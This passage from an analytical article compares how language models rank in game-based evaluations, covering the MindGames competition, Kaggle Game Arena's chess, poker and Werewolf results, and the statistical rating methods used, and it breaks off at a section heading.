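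The site's 2025 ratings are a weaker guide to how particular models rank. If the 38,000 matches were spread evenly, each model would have played about 1,300 games, but only about 44 of each type. With 44 games, a win rate has a margin of error of 15 percentage points. Guertler and colleagues call their published rankings preliminary. They add that results also reflect how well a model understands the rules and the required format, and that some reasoning models revealed their own cards or roles during play. The models rated included OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken.

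### The MindGames competition

MindGames ran from July to November 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. In the first stage, teams could revise their agents at any time, and some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak opponents that were always available. The organisers therefore reset all ratings for the final stage, which had 4,264 games. The results below come from that stage, except where a team reported its own tests.

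The organisers chose four games:

| Game | Players | Interests | After an invalid move | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 2 | opposed | two in a row lose the game | 8.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | mixed | the software plays "cooperate" | 0% |
| Codenames | two pairs | shared within a pair | an illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | two opposed teams | two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player | 50.3% |

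In Colonel Blotto, two commanders secretly divide 20 units among three battlefields. Whoever sends more units to a field takes it, and whoever takes two fields wins the round. A game has up to nine rounds, so a player can study the opponent's habits. No fixed division is safe, because some other division beats it.

The prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds. In each round, the three players talk, then choose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate or defect. A pair earns 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Only the highest total wins, which makes a well-timed betrayal more valuable than the extra points alone would make it. If everyone always cooperates, all three finish on 30 and share the win, but a player who instead betrays both others in the last round wins alone, 34 to 27.

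In Codenames, one partner sees which of 25 words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue. The other partner guesses the words. Secret Mafia is a version of Werewolf with two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers.

Teams could enter an efficient division, for open models of up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or an unlimited division with no restrictions. In each division, the organisers ranked agents separately on Secret Mafia and on the other three games together, which they called the generalization track. An agent's final score in that track matches the average of its three TrueSkill ratings.

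### An 8-billion-parameter model ahead of GPT-5

In2AI, a team from Innopolis University in Russia, won the generalization track in both divisions with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The team had trained the model on the games by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. In the unlimited division, In2AI faced GPT-5, which marks 150 points on the ECI. The team RLGaming had given GPT-5 separate prompts for each game but no further training.

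| Division | Agent | Base model and method | Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | In2AI | Qwen3-8B, trained | 44.5 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 |
| Unlimited | RLGaming | GPT-5, prompted | 46.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| Efficient | In2AI | Qwen3-8B, trained | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Efficient | STARS | Qwen3-8B, untrained, writes code | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
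| Efficient | RLGaming | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |
| Efficient | Odyssean | Qwen3-8B, trained | 5.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 | 16.6 |

It is remarkable that a model of this size kept up with GPT-5, but its lead is small. The GPT-5 agent had the higher rating at Colonel Blotto and Codenames, and the TrueSkill ratings imply that it would have about a 59% chance of beating In2AI's agent in a single game of Blotto. In2AI came first only because its agent was 4.6 points ahead at the prisoner's dilemma. If the errors in the six ratings are independent, there is about a three-in-four chance that In2AI's agent was really better on average.

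In2AI also had at least twelve variants of its model in the unlimited rankings, with different sampling settings and amounts of training. The variant with the winning score had the team's highest ratings at Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma. The highest of many uncertain ratings tends to be inflated by luck, so the true gap may be even smaller. In the efficient division, Codenames had little influence on the final order because the ranked agents' ratings ranged over only 5 points in that game, compared with 31 at Blotto and 20 at the prisoner's dilemma.

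### How In2AI trained its model

Training on such games is difficult because the reward comes at the end, after many moves by several players. In2AI's software first checked every move for format and legality. If a move broke a rule, the game stopped and the software recorded who was responsible. It then calculated rewards more detailed than a win or a loss, such as the share of rounds won at Blotto.

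Next, the software removed from the training data any moves that it could not score. For example, if a model gave a good clue at Codenames and its partner answered with unreadable text, the software removed the clue because it had led to no guess. The unreadable answer stayed in the data with a penalty, to teach the model to keep to the format. Related moves shared the credit for a result, and a move received more credit if the player went on to win the game.

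Rewards from different games are not comparable, so In2AI compared each move's reward only with others from the same game. If the average reward were 0.4 in Codenames and 0.7 in Blotto, a reward of 0.6 would make the model more likely to repeat a Codenames move but less likely to repeat a Blotto move. The team also left out the usual penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, which allowed training to change the model more.

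In2AI first trained its model against gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, prompted to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical. It later added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a much larger Qwen model, and kept the earlier opponents so that its model wouldn't lose the ability to play against them. In2AI's model had therefore practised against the base model of its main rival, RLGaming's GPT-5 agent, which had no corresponding training against In2AI.

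The comparison with STARS shows more directly how much results can differ between teams using the same base model. STARS also used Qwen3-8B but left it untrained and had it write and run short programs to check its moves. In the same pool of opponents, In2AI averaged 7.4 points more, leading by 14.2 points at the prisoner's dilemma, 5.0 at Blotto and 3.1 at Codenames. RLGaming also found Codenames the hardest game to improve by training on examples, probably because finding a good clue depends on broad knowledge of words rather than on patterns a model can copy.

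### A network of 6.8 million parameters

Team GB used a much smaller agent that isn't a language model. Its network has 6.8 million parameters, about 1,200 times fewer than Qwen3-8B, and processes each position as a graph of connected points, such as battlefields with their troops. The network first learned by playing. Two language models then proposed moves, and the team simulated four continuations of each proposal and trained a teacher model on the better moves. The small network then learned to copy the teacher's choices in 2,000 positions before it went back to learning by playing.

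In the team's own tests, the network won 78.4% of 1,000 games of Colonel Blotto. The reported margin of error, about one percentage point, looks too narrow, since 1,000 independent games would give about 2.6 points. Practice alone had given a 58.4% win rate, and copying the teacher raised it to 67.9%. But against language-model opponents, the team reports only a rise in win rate from 46.2% to 55.6% after the copying stage. So the 78.4% result does not show that the network would win nearly four in five games against a model such as GPT-5.

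A network that can't read or write played Blotto competently, though most general benchmarks would be unable to score it. General ability is therefore not necessary for a game with simple moves and few possible positions, although Team GB needed language models as teachers.

### Forfeits in the rankings

Wang and colleagues found that agents broke the rules less often in the second stage than in the first. In Codenames, the share of games with these errors fell from 85.4% to 38.6%, but errors remained frequent enough to affect the rankings.

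The recorded error rate in the prisoner's dilemma is 0% because the software replaced every unreadable decision with "cooperate" and continued the game. An opponent who defected then earned 5 points instead of the 1 they would have received if both had defected, so these unrecorded errors may have decided games. In2AI's overall lead over GPT-5 depends on its result in this game, but it is unclear whether such errors contributed to that lead.

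In Colonel Blotto, the average error rate was low, but one agent made most of the errors. Odyssean's small model forfeited 77 of its 79 games in the efficient division, so its rating of 5.5 reflects an inability to submit legal moves and is almost no evidence about its strategy. Seventy-one of those forfeits came against one opponent, team Corleone's agent, which won 73 of its 183 games. Corleone's agent won only 2 of the 112 games that Odyssean's model didn't forfeit. The three top-ranked agents benefited from only six forfeits in total, so their order is much more reliable.

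In Codenames, a team that gave an illegal clue lost the game. Among the five ranked agents in the efficient division, the three that gave illegal clues in fewer than 10% of their games took the first three places. STARS and Odyssean, which gave them in about a quarter of their games, took the last two. The five agents made 43 such errors, but the published column for opponents' errors adds up to 129, or three for every error. Each player has only two opponents, so the column evidently also includes errors by partners, which make the player lose.

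The distortion was greatest in Secret Mafia. The top agent in the efficient division, another RLGaming entry, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of them. Sixty-one of those games ended when another player forfeited. Much of this came from one agent, from the team Order of the Phoenix, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The division had only seven ranked agents and each game had six seats, so the others all played against it repeatedly.

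Wang and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from these results. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the median failed game stops before half the expected length, a high rank mainly shows that an agent survives other players' mistakes. Secret Mafia meets both conditions. Its failed games lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a full game takes eight to twelve. Codenames exceeds the 30% threshold, but its failed games lasted three to four turns, closer to half the usual length. Wang and colleagues treat the Codenames ranking as a measure of both strategy and rule-following.

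The rule is useful as a warning, but it uses averages for a whole game, so Colonel Blotto would pass even though Corleone's win rate there is almost entirely an artefact. The rule is also little help in comparing agents that rarely make mistakes. At Secret Mafia, Odyssean's agent made no errors and still finished third, behind two agents that made a few, so avoiding errors can't explain the order at the top.

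*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a better solution. It separately estimates how likely an agent is to complete a game without failing and how likely it is to win a valid game. Under this method, Odyssean's Blotto agent would have very low reliability, and its strategic ability would be almost unknown because it played only two clean games.

### Does the result count against general rankings?

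One can object that the contest between In2AI and GPT-5 compared whole systems, not just base models. In2AI used a small model with special training and sampling settings tuned for each game, while GPT-5 was a large model with some prompts. General rankings order base models under standard conditions, so nobody should expect them to account for months of work on one side. In2AI's method also requires access to a model's weights, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-5, so we don't know how well GPT-5 would play after the same training.

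The objection is correct for base models. Agents built on Qwen3-8B came first, second and last in the same division, against the same pool of opponents, so most of the variation among them must come from what the teams did with the model. General ability also clearly helped the two other leading teams, which did much better with GPT-5 than with small models they had trained themselves. RLGaming scored 37.1 with GPT-5 and 25.8 with its trained Llama. These scores come from different divisions, but In2AI's own model scored only 3.8 points more in the unlimited division, so the pool of opponents explains perhaps a third of the difference. Odyssean scored 34.2 with GPT-5, which placed third in the unlimited division, and only 16.6 with its trained model, partly because of the forfeits.

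Anyone choosing an agent for a real negotiation or game is also choosing the system around the model, which can matter more than the model's rank. One team that used GPT-5 mini for Secret Mafia reported a win rate of 15% with minimal prompts and 32% with advice on strategy. When the team divided the work between one agent that assessed the situation and another that acted, the win rate rose to 70%. The team ran these tests itself, probably on few games, but the difference is too large to ignore.

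Extra software doesn't always help. When RLGaming added a memory for past statements to Qwen3-8B, its win rate at Secret Mafia fell from 25% to 16.7%. The same design reached 45% only after RLGaming trained the model on games played by a stronger one. The team Tungsten independently found that a small untrained model played worse with a memory than without one.

The unlimited division's results at Secret Mafia allow a rough comparison with general rankings:

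| Agent | Base model | TrueSkill | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revac_8 | GPT-5 mini (probably) | 13.9 ± 3.3 | 52 | 82.7% |
| CerebrAI | GPT-5 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 50 | 82.0% |
| RLGaming | GPT-5 nano | 3.2 ± 2.6 | 52 | 75.0% |
| gemini-2.5-stage-2 | Gemini 2.5 | −3.4 ± 2.1 | 74 | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b-4 | gpt-oss-120B | −3.7 ± 1.3 | 538 | 50.6% |

A general ranking would put GPT-5 above its smaller versions, mini and nano, yet an agent that seems to have run on mini came first. It used separate modules to review the evidence, keep track of alliances and choose a tone of voice. The Gemini entry finished well below agents on OpenAI's two smaller models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena's text ranking in October 2025 with 1451 points, according to its *Leaderboard Overview*. The entry's name doesn't specify which version of Gemini 2.5 it used. The agents' ratings all come from the game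 with the most errors, and the top two differ by less than one and a half standard errors. These results are better evidence that the software around a model matters than that LMArena ranked the models in the wrong order.

A proper test would hold the harness constant and change the model, then do the reverse. *lmgame-Bench* lets researchers do this by switching perception, memory and reasoning modules on or off. It tested 13 models on six video and puzzle games and found that results in individual games correlated with core abilities of language models. But the models didn't play against each other, so this finding doesn't show which of two models would win a contest.

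### Training for the opponents one expects

A trained agent may also have learned to beat particular opponents rather than to play well. RLGaming reported this problem in its own entry. Its trained Llama had settled on troop divisions in Blotto that countered patterns it had met in training. In the prisoner's dilemma, it tended to always defect and won only 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage.

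Constant defection can lose in the three-player game. If two players cooperate with everyone in the first round and the third defects, the defector earns 10 points and the others earn 3 each. If the other two then cooperate with each other and defect against the third, they earn 4 points each per round and the defector earns 2. After five rounds, they have 19 points each and the defector has 18. Constant defection never finishes behind a single opponent, but it can lose to two who cooperate with each other, and an agent that had practised only against defectors would have no reason to discover this.

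In2AI reduced the risk by training against a range of models and personalities, and the final results suggest that this worked against the other entrants. But teams in the generalization track knew all three games in advance and had three months to practise them, so despite its name, the track did not test how agents handle new games. We therefore can't infer from In2AI's success whether its model would beat GPT-5 at a fourth game, where GPT-5's broader knowledge should be more useful.

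New opponents would also test the agents' flexibility. Using a fixed set of opponents would make ratings from different years comparable. Wang and colleagues have published a set of leading agents from the efficient division, with their ratings frozen, and anyone can test a new agent against them in 198 games. Only 30 of those games are Blotto, so a win rate in Blotto would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

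*BotzoneBench* (2026) tests language models against specialised game programs of graded strength instead of a changing field of opponents. It covers five leading models and eight board and card games, and the best model matched middle- to high-tier programs in several of them. So the strongest specialised programs are probably still ahead, even in games that language models now play well.

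## Kaggle Game Arena: the same models at chess, poker and Werewolf

In MindGames, every team built its own agent, so the results don't show how one model's rank changes from game to game. Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle, allows that comparison. The models play with default settings and no tools or extra training, and every model in a game gets the same harness. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eleven of the leading models in February 2026. All eleven played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf. Google also makes Gemini, one of the competitors, but the organisers have published the software and game records, so others can check the results.

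### Three games

In chess, each pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour. Before every move, the model received the position in standard notation and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it proposed an illegal move, the harness reported only that the move was illegal and let it try again. A fourth failure in a row lost the game. Ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit that sets the weakest model to 0.

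The poker game was heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share five more, and may bet up to all their chips. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands in episodes of 100, and both players started every hand with 100 big blinds. The harness showed each model all earlier hands of the episode, including the cards the opponent had held, so it could learn the opponent's habits. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice and swapped the players' seats and cards the second time.

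The score is the number of big blinds won per 100 hands. Each model played about 180,000 hands, so GPT-5.2's score has a margin of error of about 7 big blinds. With 3,800 hands per model, as in the online tournament PokerBattle, the margin would be almost 50, too wide to tell whether even GPT-5.2 was a winning player.

The Werewolf dataset has 31,472 games. Each game had eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor, who protects one player each night. By day, the survivors spoke in turn, then voted on whom to expel. In trials under the usual rules, with Gemini 3 Pro in all eight seats, the villagers' side won 73% of games, because the seer could reveal their role at once and the doctor could protect the seer every night. The organisers then barred the doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row, made tied votes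 expel nobody and rotated the speaking order. These changes lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%.

### Three different orders

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (equilibrium rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 | −0.36% |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | −5.28% |
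| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 | −3.67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

Some press coverage missed the differences between games. On 2 February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places at chess and Werewolf, and that the poker results would follow two days later. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* credited the two models with the top spots in all the rankings, but at poker Flash came sixth of ten and Pro eighth.

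Spearman's rho between the chess and poker rankings is 0.12 for the nine models other than DeepSeek and Haiku. Adding DeepSeek, which came last at chess and seventh at poker, brings the sum of squared rank differences to 138 and rho to 1 − 828/990 = 0.16. With only ten models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 0.72, so the two rankings could be unrelated or could agree fairly well.

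Among the eight models that played Werewolf, Werewolf results correlate more strongly with chess (rho = 0.62) than with poker (rho = 0.21), even though Werewolf and poker both involve hidden information.

Much of the disagreement between the chess and poker rankings comes from the two Gemini models. Without them, rho over the other eight models is 0.62. Dropping models after seeing the results is not a valid way to estimate a correlation, but it shows where the rankings differ.

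### What any general ranking could have achieved

These results limit how well any single list could predict both games. If chess and poker have a rank correlation of *r*, a third ranking that agrees equally well with both can have a correlation *a* with each of at most

$$a=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

The chess and poker orders correlate at *r* = 0.16, so no single ranking can correlate above 0.76 with both. A ranking near that limit would have to put GPT-5.2 and o3 at the top and Gemini 3 Pro near the middle. A ranking that correlated at 0.9 with the chess order could reach at most 0.58 with the poker order. A general ranking could therefore be a useful guide to both games, but not an excellent guide to both.

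Companies' own product lines provide a crude general ranking. Google places Pro above Flash, Anthropic places Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, and GPT-5.2 is far stronger than GPT-5 mini. The higher-ranked model did better in all five of these comparisons at chess, all three possible at Werewolf, and two of three at poker, where Flash finished ahead of Pro. General ability therefore predicts well which of two models from the same company will do better. The surprises are mostly between models from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far below GPT-5 mini at chess, with a predicted 16% of the points in a match between them, but finished 112 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of it at poker.

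### Illegal moves at chess

Weak chess players in this group often lost track of the board. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed fewer than one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, when models could rely on openings they had memorised. A common mistake was to leave the king in check.

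In chess, the weaker models made worse legal moves as well as more illegal ones. Losses through illegal moves can distort a ranking, as in MindGames, but they don't explain the whole chess order. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess program Stockfish to estimate each side's chances after every move. The models were roughly level in the opening, but in the middle of the game the strongest steadily improved their positions while DeepSeek and the Claude models fell behind.

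Familiar openings don't explain the order either. When they could choose the opening, the models always played the Sicilian Defence. In a second tournament, games began from 20 different popular openings. Flash moved ahead of Pro, but the order of the eleven models was otherwise the same.

A model that can't keep track of a chessboard for 50 moves can still play poker profitably. Poker requires much less memory for positions, because the harness describes each hand in full and a player has only a few kinds of action. Illegal actions also do less damage, because after two in a row the harness makes the model check or fold, so it loses at most that hand.

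### Gemini's passive poker

Gemini 3 Pro lost at poker largely because it folded too many hands. It voluntarily put money into 55% of pots, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2. When an opponent raised against its big blind, it folded 44% of the time and re-raised only 6% of the time. In the same position, GPT-5.2 folded 8% of the time and re-raised 35% of the time.

Folding so often loses a lot of chips with only two players, because each must post the big blind every other hand. Over 100 hands, a model has the big blind in 50. If the opponent raises in 85% of those, Gemini 3 Pro would fold about 19 hands and lose one big blind each time, whereas GPT-5.2 would fold about three. Some of these folds are correct, but Gemini 3 Pro also folded many hands that poker solvers (programs that compute near-equilibrium play) routinely keep. One possible reason is that much poker advice is written for tables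 of six or nine, where a player should fold most hands.

Models that entered more pots tended to win more. The rank correlation between the share of pots entered and winnings is 0.54 across all ten models and 0.85 without GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini entered 90% of pots and raised 98% of the time when it had the small blind, but it lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 75. Grok 4, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 all made money, but Grok 4 reraised 57% of the time when facing a raise, while the two Claude models mostly called.

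The poker prompt told models to maximise their expected winnings, starting from game-theoretically optimal play and departing from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wrote it with professional players. They made the goal explicit because a model without a clear one might protect its chips or try to play entertainingly. The chess prompt called for the strongest move for similar reasons, and the Werewolf prompt told models to put their team's victory above their own survival.

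All models received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro lost, but it may have affected models differently. One model might respond to the word "optimal" by playing with balanced aggression, and another by playing cautiously. Testing a different poker prompt would show how much the ranking depends on the wording, which mattered a great deal for several models in GTBench.

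### Matches won and chips won

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also counted how many poker matches each model won against each opponent. GPT-5.2 won 57% to 76% of its matches against each of the nine other models. GPT-5 mini, last in the table by a wide margin, won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Each pairing played 200 episodes, in 100 mirrored pairs, so 65% is well beyond what luck would produce, but 55% could be luck.

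By the Elo formula, a 65% win rate would put GPT-5 mini 108 points above Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5 mini lost to the other seven opponents by wide margins, and a single rating can't account for both results unless those opponents also beat Gemini 3 Pro by wide margins. The models' styles may explain why GPT-5 mini beat only Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini raised nearly every hand, and Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises more often than any other model.

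Grok 4 finished third in chips, winning 27 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning match record against only three of its nine opponents. It beat one of the three, GPT-5 mini, in 90% of their matches. Its profit came from large wins over a few opponents. Chip winnings predict long-run profit, while win rate predicts who will be ahead after a session of 100 hands, so the better measure depends on what is at stake.

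Chip totals also depend heavily on which weak players are at the table. Winnings and losses across the ten models sum to zero, and GPT-5 mini's losses equal about two-thirds of what the six winning models earned. On average, GPT-5 mini's losses add 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to an opponent's overall result. That is nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit and more than Gemini 3 Flash's, although the actual amount won from GPT-5 mini varies by model.

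The published win rates come close to proving a cycle. GPT-5 mini won more matches than it lost against both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Grok 4 beat GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 had a winning record against only two other models. Unless those were the two Gemini models, at least one Gemini model at least broke even against Grok 4, which would complete the cycle. But Grok 4's aggressive style may well have worked against both Gemini models, in which case there would be no cycle here.

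### Ratings that allow for cycles

Several statistical methods can represent results that don't fit a single list. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two. Their multidimensional Elo gives each player extra numbers besides the usual rating. In its simplest form, the predicted chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j+x_iy_j-y_ix_j)}}$$

where *r* is a rating and *x* and *y* describe a player's style. If the styles are identical, the last two terms cancel and only the ratings matter. Now give three players the same rating, and place their styles at equal distances around a circle with a radius of √3. Each player then beats the next one round the circle 93% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The price of this flexibility is that the method must estimate more numbers from the same games, so it can mistake luck for style.

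The second method, Nash averaging, is based on a game in which two people each choose a model and the payoff is the expected result between the two models. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of models, and each model is rated by its expected result against that mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its choices most evenly.

In the field of six rock players, one paper and one scissors, paper came first because there were so many rocks. Nash averaging fixes this problem. At equilibrium, the six rocks share a probability of one third, and paper and scissors have one third each. Every player then has a rating of zero, and adding more rocks doesn't change that. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) counts this invariance to clones among the method's main advantages. It matters for language models because companies often enter several similar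 ones.

Nash averaging, however, would discard most of the evidence from the poker matches. GPT-5.2 beat everyone, so both people would always choose it, and every other model's rating would depend only on its matches against GPT-5.2, which make up nine of the 45 pairings. o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each won 42% of those matches and would tie for second place, although o3 won far more chips overall. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism, that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks even when much more data exists.

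### Rating eight players with different roles

The Werewolf ratings come from a related method, which Liu, Gemp and colleagues developed for chat answers in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Their method adds a third player, who chooses the question. The other two players each choose a model and want it to give the better answer, while the third earns more when the question clearly separates the models. Easy questions that all models answer equally well therefore have little influence, however common they are.

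In Game Arena's version, the third player chooses a Werewolf role instead of a question. Let *v*(*a*, *k*) be the share of games that model *a* wins in role *k*. If one player chooses model *a*, the other model *b* and the third role *k*, their payoffs are

$$u_a=v(a,k)-v(b,k),\qquad u_b=-u_a,\qquad u_{\text{role}}=|u_a|$$

If model A wins 70% of its games as seer and model B wins 50%, but they win 56% and 55% as villagers, the third player earns 0.20 for choosing the seer role and only 0.01 for choosing the villager role. A comparison of these two models would therefore give the seer role more weight. The method then looks for a correlated equilibrium, in which a neutral party draws all three players' choices together and no player gains by departing from the choice they receive. Among these equilibria, it again picks the one that spreads its choices most widely. It also gives less weight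 to differences that could easily be due to luck.

A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles that this equilibrium selects. No model can do much better than zero against an equilibrium, which is why the best rating is only 0.10% and the others are negative. The breakdown by role shows weaknesses that don't appear in an overall win rate. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as seers, perhaps because they revealed what they knew in ways that drew suspicion.

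This method accounts for roles, but it can't represent a cycle among models in the same role. Within a role, each model has one win rate, averaged over all the other players it met. If A's rate is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead looked for cycles by counting how often each model won when another lost, and found none. Gemini 3 Pro came out ahead of all seven other models, Flash of six, GPT-5.2 of five, and so on down to GPT-5 mini.

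The Werewolf ranking was the same under Elo and two voting methods. The Elo ratings spanned only 151 points, compared with 1,325 at chess. A player's results in Werewolf also depend on its teammates and the role it draws, so even a much better model wins only somewhat more often.

The Werewolf data also show that cycles can easily appear by chance. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games from the full set, they found an average of two cycles per sample. In samples as large as the full set, they found about one cycle per 21 samples. A cycle in a small tournament is therefore weak evidence of a real cycle.

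### Ten games and a unified leaderboard

By November 2026, Game Arena had grown to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* covers 39 models and 147,015 episodes, including 29,932 poker matches of 100 hands each. Besides chess and poker, the suite includes checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which players try to join all their pieces into one group. Dark Hex is a connection game in which players can't see each other's stones. Bargaining is much like GTBench's negotiation. The other two are team games. Word Association resembles Codenames, and in the Coin Game, partners collect coins on a grid without talking to each other.

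The unified leaderboard fits one Bradley-Terry rating per model across all ten games. It weights each result by 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of results from the same game, so all games count equally. It counts each poker match only as a win or a loss, so the size of a win no longer matters.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356), GPT-6 Astra (313) and GPT-5.5 (284). The first three had not played poker, the game in which some earlier Gemini models did worst. The overall order is still fairly robust. Dropping any single game and refitting the ratings leaves the same four models on top, and Kendall's tau with the full ranking stays between 0.93 and 0.97.

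The individual games agree much less. Here are the rank correlations of each game's ratings with those at chess and poker, for the 28 models that played poker (26 for Word Association):

| Game | Rho with chess | Rho with poker |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Four in a Row | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Word Association | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Coin Game | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Checkers | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lines of Action | 0.52 | 0.63 |
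| Bargaining | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Poker | 0.34 | – |

Every correlation is positive, so models that are good at one game tend to be good at others. Poker is the outlier, and hidden information alone can't be the reason, because Dark Hex also has hidden information and correlates most strongly with chess. Experts who rated the games from 0 to 5 gave Dark Hex 4.25 for planning and 3.25 for reasoning about uncertainty, compared with 2.93 and 4.93 for poker. A game with a hidden board may still mainly reward planning on a board, although only four people rated Dark Hex and they often disagreed.

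The correlation of 0.34 between chess and poker has an interval from −0.04 to 0.63, and it again depends heavily on Google's models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are fourth and fifth of the 28 models at chess but last and second to last at poker. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.58. Gemini 3.7 Flash is third at chess and fifth at poker, so not all of Google's models are weak at poker.

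The earlier reversals also recurred. Five models appear in both sets of chess and poker results: Gemini 3 Flash, o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their chess order is the same in both sets, and so is their poker order. The differences between their chess and poker rankings are therefore stable features of these models rather than accidents of one tournament.

### General rankings and the ten games

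Six of the models have scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index: Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Astra, Argon and Carbon. The rank correlation between these scores and their unified game ratings is 0.31. For the eight individual games that all six played, the correlation is always positive, ranging from 0.14 in the Coin Game to 0.77 in Bargaining; at chess it is 0.37. LMArena's November ratings, which include Claude Opus 4.6 but not Astra, correlate at 0.52 with the unified ratings. Six models, all of them strong, are far too few to determine which general ranking better predicts game results.

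Comparing models within a product line again allows a test over a wider range. Fourteen pairs consist of a cheaper and a more expensive model from the same company and generation, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The more expensive model has the higher unified rating in all 14 pairs and the higher chess rating in 13. Only six of the pairs competed at poker. The more expensive model is ahead in four of them, and the differences in the other two are within the margin of error.

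On the unified scale, two models differ by 92 points on average, which implies a 63% win rate for the stronger one. Within a single game, the average difference is 235 points, or 79%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate this. In the first release, their unified ratings were 247 and 243, and in 378 direct matches Opus 5 won 170, Sol won 169 and 39 were drawn. But the results depended on the game:

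| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four board games other than chess | 54 | 1 | 13 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Based on the unified ratings alone, every one of these contests should have been even. Each model tended to do better where it reasoned longer than its opponent. Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) per turn as Sol in the four board games, and Sol used slightly more than twice as many as Opus 5 at poker and Bargaining. Chess was an exception, since Opus 5 reasoned a little longer but lost every game.

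Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, ranks first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 at Dots and Boxes. It used about 46,000 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model, so it may have hit a time or length limit rather than misjudged the game.

The harness affects the ratings too. During 2026, the organisers retested eight models with an updated harness. All eight gained points, with an average gain of 66 and a gain of 101 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the November leaderboard, only 89 points separate seventh place from 23rd.

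## GENSTRAT: newly generated card games compared with LMArena

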